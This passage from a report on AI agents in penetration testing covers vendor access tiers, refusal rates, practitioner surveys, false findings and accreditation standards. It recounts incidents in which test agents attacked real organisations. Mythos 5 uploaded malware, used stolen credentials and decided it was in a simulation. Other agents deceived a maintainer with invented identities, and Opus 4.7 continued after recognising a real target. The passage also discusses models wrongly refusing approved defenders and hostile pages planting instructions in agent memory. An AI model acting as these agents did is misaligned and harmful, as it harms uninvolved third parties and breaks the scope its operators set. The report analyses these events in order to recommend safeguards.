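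OpenAI designed and ran the test, and chose requests near the limit of what it allows, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence about everyday defensive work. The specialised model also scored below ordinary Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. A penetration tester using it might get fewer refusals but have to write more of the report.

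GPT-6 Astra is more restricted and refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits for ordinary users. OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced security work to a small group of testers. Under the later rules, Astra refuses less often only if the organisation is approved for Daybreak Red, even if the user has Blue. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red for the request itself.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests when attackers tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a gain against misuse, but the test included no legitimate requests, so it doesn't measure how many defenders the model refuses. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. A separate monitor may also pause long-running tasks that it judges unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action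 and continue, but through the API the task stops, which is a particular problem for an agent running a test overnight.

### Who is left out

Individuals can apply only for the lower tier of each programme. A freelance penetration tester may therefore get help with malware or with confirming a flaw, but not access for full penetration tests. The providers can reasonably argue that one person is harder to check than a firm with public accreditation, and that the higher tiers unlock more dangerous work. But independent testers may then have to form a company, work through an approved firm or use an open-weight model.

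By default, Anthropic's approval covers only a testing firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval for each service it offers. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may receive only the finished work. Most firms should be able to manage this because conventional penetration tests work in a similar way, but clients can't direct the agent themselves.

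Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though it warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. The Hugging Face intruder moved through several clusters in a weekend, so a company that applied after discovering such an attack would probably get its answer too late. Applying in advance would avoid this delay, but on many plans an administrator must also switch the access on after approval. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, and users of the Codex app have to turn them on for a request, so a security team should test that its access works before an emergency.

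Some organisations may not qualify. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It can also narrow or withdraw access later. These rules reduce the risk that powerful tools reach people who would misuse them, but they leave a private company to decide which defenders get access.

### Verified people and unauthorised targets

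Verifying a person doesn't establish that each test they run is authorized. An approved tester could attack a system without its owner's permission, or a criminal could steal the tester's account. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but neither company's help page describes checking the contract for each target.

The providers rely instead on making misuse riskier and easier to detect. Anthropic retains users' data by default to look for abuse, and limits how many people have higher access. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to protect their accounts with hardware security keys since September 2026. These measures should deter people who would be risking their careers and make stolen accounts less common. Some unauthorised tests will still go undetected, as they did under the older system, when anyone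 with the right skills could download the tools.

Keeping the data creates another problem, because a client may not want an AI company to store a record of its weaknesses. Anthropic makes exceptions for some organisations and plans to let others store the records in cloud systems they control. Until then, a tester with a strict confidentiality agreement may need the client's consent or a self-hosted model.

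Approved users still run into refusals, as Zhang and colleagues did with Claude in their Android tests. Those tests predate the new tiers, which begin with Opus 5.5 among the Opus models, so refusals may have become rarer. But Anthropic warns that the model and its filters may still block permitted work, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even for Daybreak Red. Neither company has published a rate of wrongful refusals for ordinary penetration tests by approved users.

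## Reports from use in authorised testing

Because researchers choose the conditions of an experiment, experiments can't show which work security teams give to agents, how long people spend checking the results, or what an agent might do that nobody thought to test for. Surveys and incident reports help with these questions, but they are weaker evidence. Surveys collect opinions, and several of those on AI penetration testing come from companies that sell it. Incident reports describe real events in detail, but the organisation involved decides what to publish, and uneventful tests are rarely reported. The two main reports of agents going beyond the limits of their tests are more credible because they embarrass the organisations that published them.

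### Which work testers give to AI

CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits security firms, surveyed 62 testing providers in 19 countries. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Catherine Jones, 2026) reports that 69% of them use AI in penetration tests, mostly general chatbots for drafting reports, summarising and analysing data. Fewer have adopted specialised AI testing platforms, so 69% is not the share of firms that let an agent run a test.

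The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61% use AI in red-team work (simulated attacks), up from 33% in 2025. Only 27% described their use of AI as mature. The survey's 14 sponsors include XBOW, which would benefit from rapid adoption.

Pentest-Tools.com, another vendor, questioned 158 practitioners over two days in June 2026 and published the results in *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026). It admitted only people who already used AI tools, so the survey can't measure adoption, but it does show how use varies by stage:

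| Stage | Share who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Scanning and discovery | 74.1% |
| Writing reports | 69.0% |
| Documenting and tracking findings | 66.5% |
| Exploiting flaws and combining them | 36.7% |
| Checking fixes and retesting | 34.8% |
| Work after a break-in | 25.3% |

The company attributes this to practitioners using AI where mistakes are easy to catch. A false entry in a scan wastes some time, while a botched exploit could bring down a client's live system. If that is right, the low figure for exploitation mostly reflects that risk and is a poor measure of agents' skill at exploiting flaws, which is very high on XBOW.

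Respondents most often named business logic as AI's main limitation. Pentest-Tools.com calls it a gap that AI "cannot close", which is too strong. One respondent's example of a flaw that humans find lets someone see another person's data by changing the user number in a web address, but Codex on GPT-5.5 solved all 15 XBOW challenges of roughly this kind in both passes. The respondents may have been judging older tools, or such flaws may be harder to spot in a large commercial application than in a benchmark.

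### False findings

The most quoted figure from the Pentest-Tools.com survey is 87.8%. It is the share of the 147 respondents with experience of AI-generated findings who had met some that needed significant manual validation. It is easy to misread as a claim about all AI findings, but it combines two answers:

- 61.2% had this problem with 5–25% of findings.
- 26.5% had it with more than a quarter of findings.

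Nearly three quarters of these users therefore put the share at a quarter or less, assuming the remaining 12% met the problem even less often. The company obscures this in *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, which says only that the 87.8% "say those findings need significant manual validation".

A finding that needs validation may still be real. In the live comparison, reviewers rejected 2 of the 11 findings from the better ARTEMIS configuration and 5 of the 11 from the other. The survey has no comparable count because nobody checked the respondents' findings. But about a third of respondents (51 of 156) named false positives or invented findings as their biggest frustration, so the problem is common.

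One respondent described spending two days on 300 findings from an AI tool, of which 250 were duplicates, unexploitable or made up, and considered this worse than doing the work by hand. Assuming eight-hour days, the respondent spent about three minutes per finding, which is rarely enough to reproduce a flaw properly. That works out to about 19 minutes for each of the remaining 50 findings, and whether the time was well spent depends on how serious those were.

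Large numbers of findings are a problem even when many of them are real. Only 20.3% of respondents had a process for handling more than 500 candidate flaws from one test, while 38.6% expected that number to strain their team and 29.7% called it unmanageable. Teams coped better if they tested often, though the groups were small.

The survey warrants caution, partly because only 18% of the respondents, or about 28 people, were penetration testers or red-teamers, while 22% were IT managers. Pentest-Tools.com also sells an AI testing product that it advertises as having "zero false positives", so the finding that false positives are the main complaint helps it market that product.

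The claim of zero false positives needs independent testing too. The company says that nothing enters a report until a controlled exploit has confirmed it, and that it tested the product in bug bounty programmes and client work. Requiring an exploit should remove many errors, but ARTEMIS also tried to reproduce its findings and still submitted false ones. The requirement may also leave out serious flaws that a tester has good reason not to exploit on a live system. ARTEMIS apparently confirmed two of its critical findings without exploiting them.

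### Acceptance by clients and standards bodies

Buyers seem more enthusiastic than testers. Synack's *The New Standard* reports that 87% of organisations have high or complete trust in AI agents for penetration testing, while 93% consider robust guardrails important or critical. Its headline says 64% of firms prefer AI tests with human validation, which Synack sells. That result is useful mainly as a sign that even a company promoting these tests expects customers to want a person involved.

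HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that also sells testing, similarly presents agents as a way to test continuously and cover more systems without replacing human skill. It bases this view on the live comparison, so it adds little independent evidence.

CREST has gone furthest towards a formal standard. In July 2026, it began accrediting firms for AI-enabled penetration testing (Simpson, 2026). One set of requirements covers how a firm governs its use of AI, and the other covers the use of AI in tests. The standard is meant to assure clients that a firm uses AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". Accreditation therefore applies to firms that supervise AI and does not mean that CREST accepts tests an agent ran alone.

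Ten firms received the first accreditations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026). The module is optional, so a CREST member without it may still use AI. Clients will probably have to ask whether a provider uses AI, and 85% of the providers in CREST's survey expect them to. Most of CREST's members make their money from human expertise, so they have an interest in rules that require it. Requiring supervision is still sensible given the false findings above and the incidents below.

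The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, requires penetration tests of many companies that handle card data. According to Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing*, the tester must be qualified and organisationally independent of the systems under test. The accompanying guidance suggests looking at certifications and past experience. An agent has neither, so a qualified person presumably has to take responsibility for the test, but the wording does not seem to prohibit that person from using an agent. A company that ran an agent on its own systems would still need an operator from outside the team that manages them.

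The PCI Security Standards Council has published guidance on using AI in compliance assessments, in which an assessor reviews documents and reports whether a company meets the standard. The Council warns that AI can produce false positives and wrong assumptions. The guidance doesn't settle whether an AI-run penetration test would count under the standard.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises clients to make sure the testing firm's contract and insurance explicitly cover what the AI does on its own, and that the contract states how the firm will use their data. This is good advice because in 2026 several agents did things their operators had not authorised.

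### Agents that left a simulated network

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents meant to attack a simulated network had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, the successor to Claude Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

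In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admits that in several cases the only protection was an alert person.

By these numbers, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%) went out of bounds. These percentages are poor estimates of how often agents would do so again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

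Several ordinary precautions were missing:

- The internet connection was open, so that agents could download tools. AISI already restricted network access more finely in its other evaluations.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the connection for attacks, or not to deceive people.
- No system was watching the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it three days later. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.
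- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended limits.

AISI had also switched off the providers' filters, as it usually does to measure a model's full ability. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) cites an Accenture security executive who thinks such tests should run on equipment with no physical connection to the internet. That would work for a simulated network, but a penetration test has to reach the client's systems. The nearest equivalent is a connection that lets the agent reach only the permitted addresses, with its tools installed beforehand.

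### Agents that entered real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations over the course of six test runs. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own runs after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that also ran the website tests with Wiz. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

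- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to get further into one security company's systems. It had considered early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
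- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, realised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match what people want). This is reasonable for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior". It is somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

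Basic arrangements were again missing. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked every route to the internet before testing, and they had no live monitoring of the logs. The first incidents date from April, but nobody noticed them until July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed either. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. IBM reports that Meta had a similar incident, also after a misconfiguration gave a model unintended internet access.

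Both disclosures are fairly credible because they document their publishers' own mistakes, though each organisation investigated itself. Both organisations were arranging outside reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Why the supervised test stayed in scope

In the live comparison with professionals, no agent left the agreed scope. Its arrangements were much closer to those of a real penetration test:

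| | AISI's simulated networks | Anthropic's exercises | University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits given to the agent | None on attacking over the internet or deceiving people | None on where to look | A list of permitted addresses |
| Supervision during the run | General security monitoring | No live monitoring | A researcher at all times, and IT staff reading the logs |
| Main models involved | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model | GPT-5, Sonnet 4 |
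| Runs that left the test | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 | 0 of 8 |

The runs on the university network all stayed in scope, but this is weak evidence that supervision works. The models were also older and less capable, and the sample was tiny, since three of the eight runs ended in a refusal or an early stall. If every run had an 8.2% chance of leaving scope, the overall rate in AISI's test, the remaining five would all stay in scope 65% of the time (0.918⁵). There are still good independent reasons to supervise.

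The low rate in Anthropic's review may also be misleading. Its 141,006 runs are those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had an open connection, and the rate among those could be far higher.

Written rules of engagement would have set several of the missing limits. But giving the agent rules isn't enough, because Mythos 5 applied the right rule after misidentifying the environment it was in. Testers should therefore enforce the scope with network controls that don't depend on the model's judgment.

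Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what happened. This is less reassuring for penetration testers, because the verified-access programmes relax some of those safeguards. Approved testers have to rely more on their own controls as providers give them more freedom.

### Passwords, proof and clean-up

The review of 111 studies that diagnosed agents' trouble between stages also contains practical recommendations, which Markovic summarises. The first concerns credentials. Before an agent uses a password or key that it has found, the reviewers want a record of:

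- where it came from
- who owns it
- which target the agent may try it on
- when it expires
- how the agent may check that it works

This record would help with reliability, since agents often try credentials on the wrong machine, but it matters even more for keeping the test within scope. A password found on a client's server may open an account at a supplier that never agreed to a test. In the Mythos 5 incident, the credentials belonged to a company that the model hadn't known existed. A harness that required a named owner and a permitted target could have stopped the agent there if it checked both against a list written by a person. If the model had filled in the record itself, it would have entered its mistaken belief.

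A penetration tester's agent reads a great deal of untrusted material, so each fact it stores needs a traceable source. Errors are one risk, and deliberate attacks are another. One study in the review covered by Markovic found that a hostile web page can plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, which then affect its work on other sites. Few existing systems seem ready to trace what they store. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes methods for verifying where an agent's stored information came from as relatively immature, and faults several systems for lacking runtime checks on trust between agents.

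The reviewers also want something other than the model that took an action to confirm its effects. On a test system, a program can do this by replaying the exploit, as in the Android study by Zhang and colleagues. On a client's live system, a tester may have to look at the affected page or account, which takes longer but would have caught ARTEMIS's false report of a successful login. Using a second model is cheaper, but the same response may mislead it too unless it checks different evidence.

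The reviewers recommend that a testing system restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that the agent changed, and that evaluations measure how well it does so. In the AISI incident, later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, and AISI had to work with GitHub, where the agent had been active, to clean up. On a client's network, a forgotten account or weakened setting could help a real intruder. Reversing changes is much easier if the harness logs each one as it happens, because the record of them may be lost when the model summarises its memory.

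The reviewers also want evaluations to record locked accounts, disrupted services and any alerts the agent set off. Benchmarks usually omit these, but a client would care about all three.

### Who does what, and what checking costs

The surveys, incidents and experiments together suggest this division of labour:

| Stage | Agent | Tester | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Summarise documents, draft a plan | Agree the scope, set network limits and stopping conditions | That the limits actually block other systems |
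| Discovery | Scan, sort results, follow up leads | Suggest other places to look | Areas the agent skipped |
| Exploitation | Try likely flaws, collect evidence | Approve risky actions, redirect a stuck agent | That each flaw is real |
| Moving further | Propose the next step, record credentials | Confirm that the next system is in scope | Who owns each credential and system |
| Clean-up | List and reverse its changes | Agree with the client that the system is restored | Anything missing from the list |
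| Reporting and retesting | Draft the report, repeat tests after repairs | Judge severity for the client's business, sign the report | Evidence, severity and remedies |

How much a tester should delegate to an agent depends on the target. An agent could reasonably handle the whole attack on an isolated copy of an application, where a mistake would harm nobody, but a tester might approve each exploit before the agent runs it on a hospital's live network.

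Checking takes skilled people's time, which is one reason the savings are smaller than you would expect from model fees alone. Catherine Jones writes that AI can reduce manual effort without lowering a firm's costs, at least in the short term, because the firm also has to pay for validation and review. Many providers use the time they save to investigate more deeply instead of cutting prices.

The live comparison gives a rough idea of the size of this cost. If a person spends t hours checking each finding and earns $60 an hour, the rate that Lin and colleagues used, then:

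cost per valid finding = (model fees + 60 × t × findings submitted) ÷ valid findings

The two ARTEMIS configurations each submitted 11 findings. Over the ten hours that counted, the GPT-5 version cost about $182 and produced six valid findings, while the mixed-model version cost about $590 and produced nine.

| Checking time per finding | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $66 |
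| 15 minutes | $58 | $84 |
| 30 minutes | $85 | $102 |
| 1 hour | $140 | $139 |
| 2 hours | $250 | $212 |

A professional at the same hourly rate averaged about $87 per valid finding. The mixed-model version costs less than that only if checking takes under about 18 minutes per finding, and the GPT-5 version only if it takes under about 31 minutes. The mixed-model version has three times the model fees, but fewer of its findings are false, so it becomes the cheaper of the two when checking takes more than roughly an hour per finding.

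The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because a careful client would also check some of a professional's findings, although only 2 of the professionals' 71 were invalid. But it also leaves out the cost of constant supervision, which at the same hourly rate would add $600 to either configuration over ten hours.
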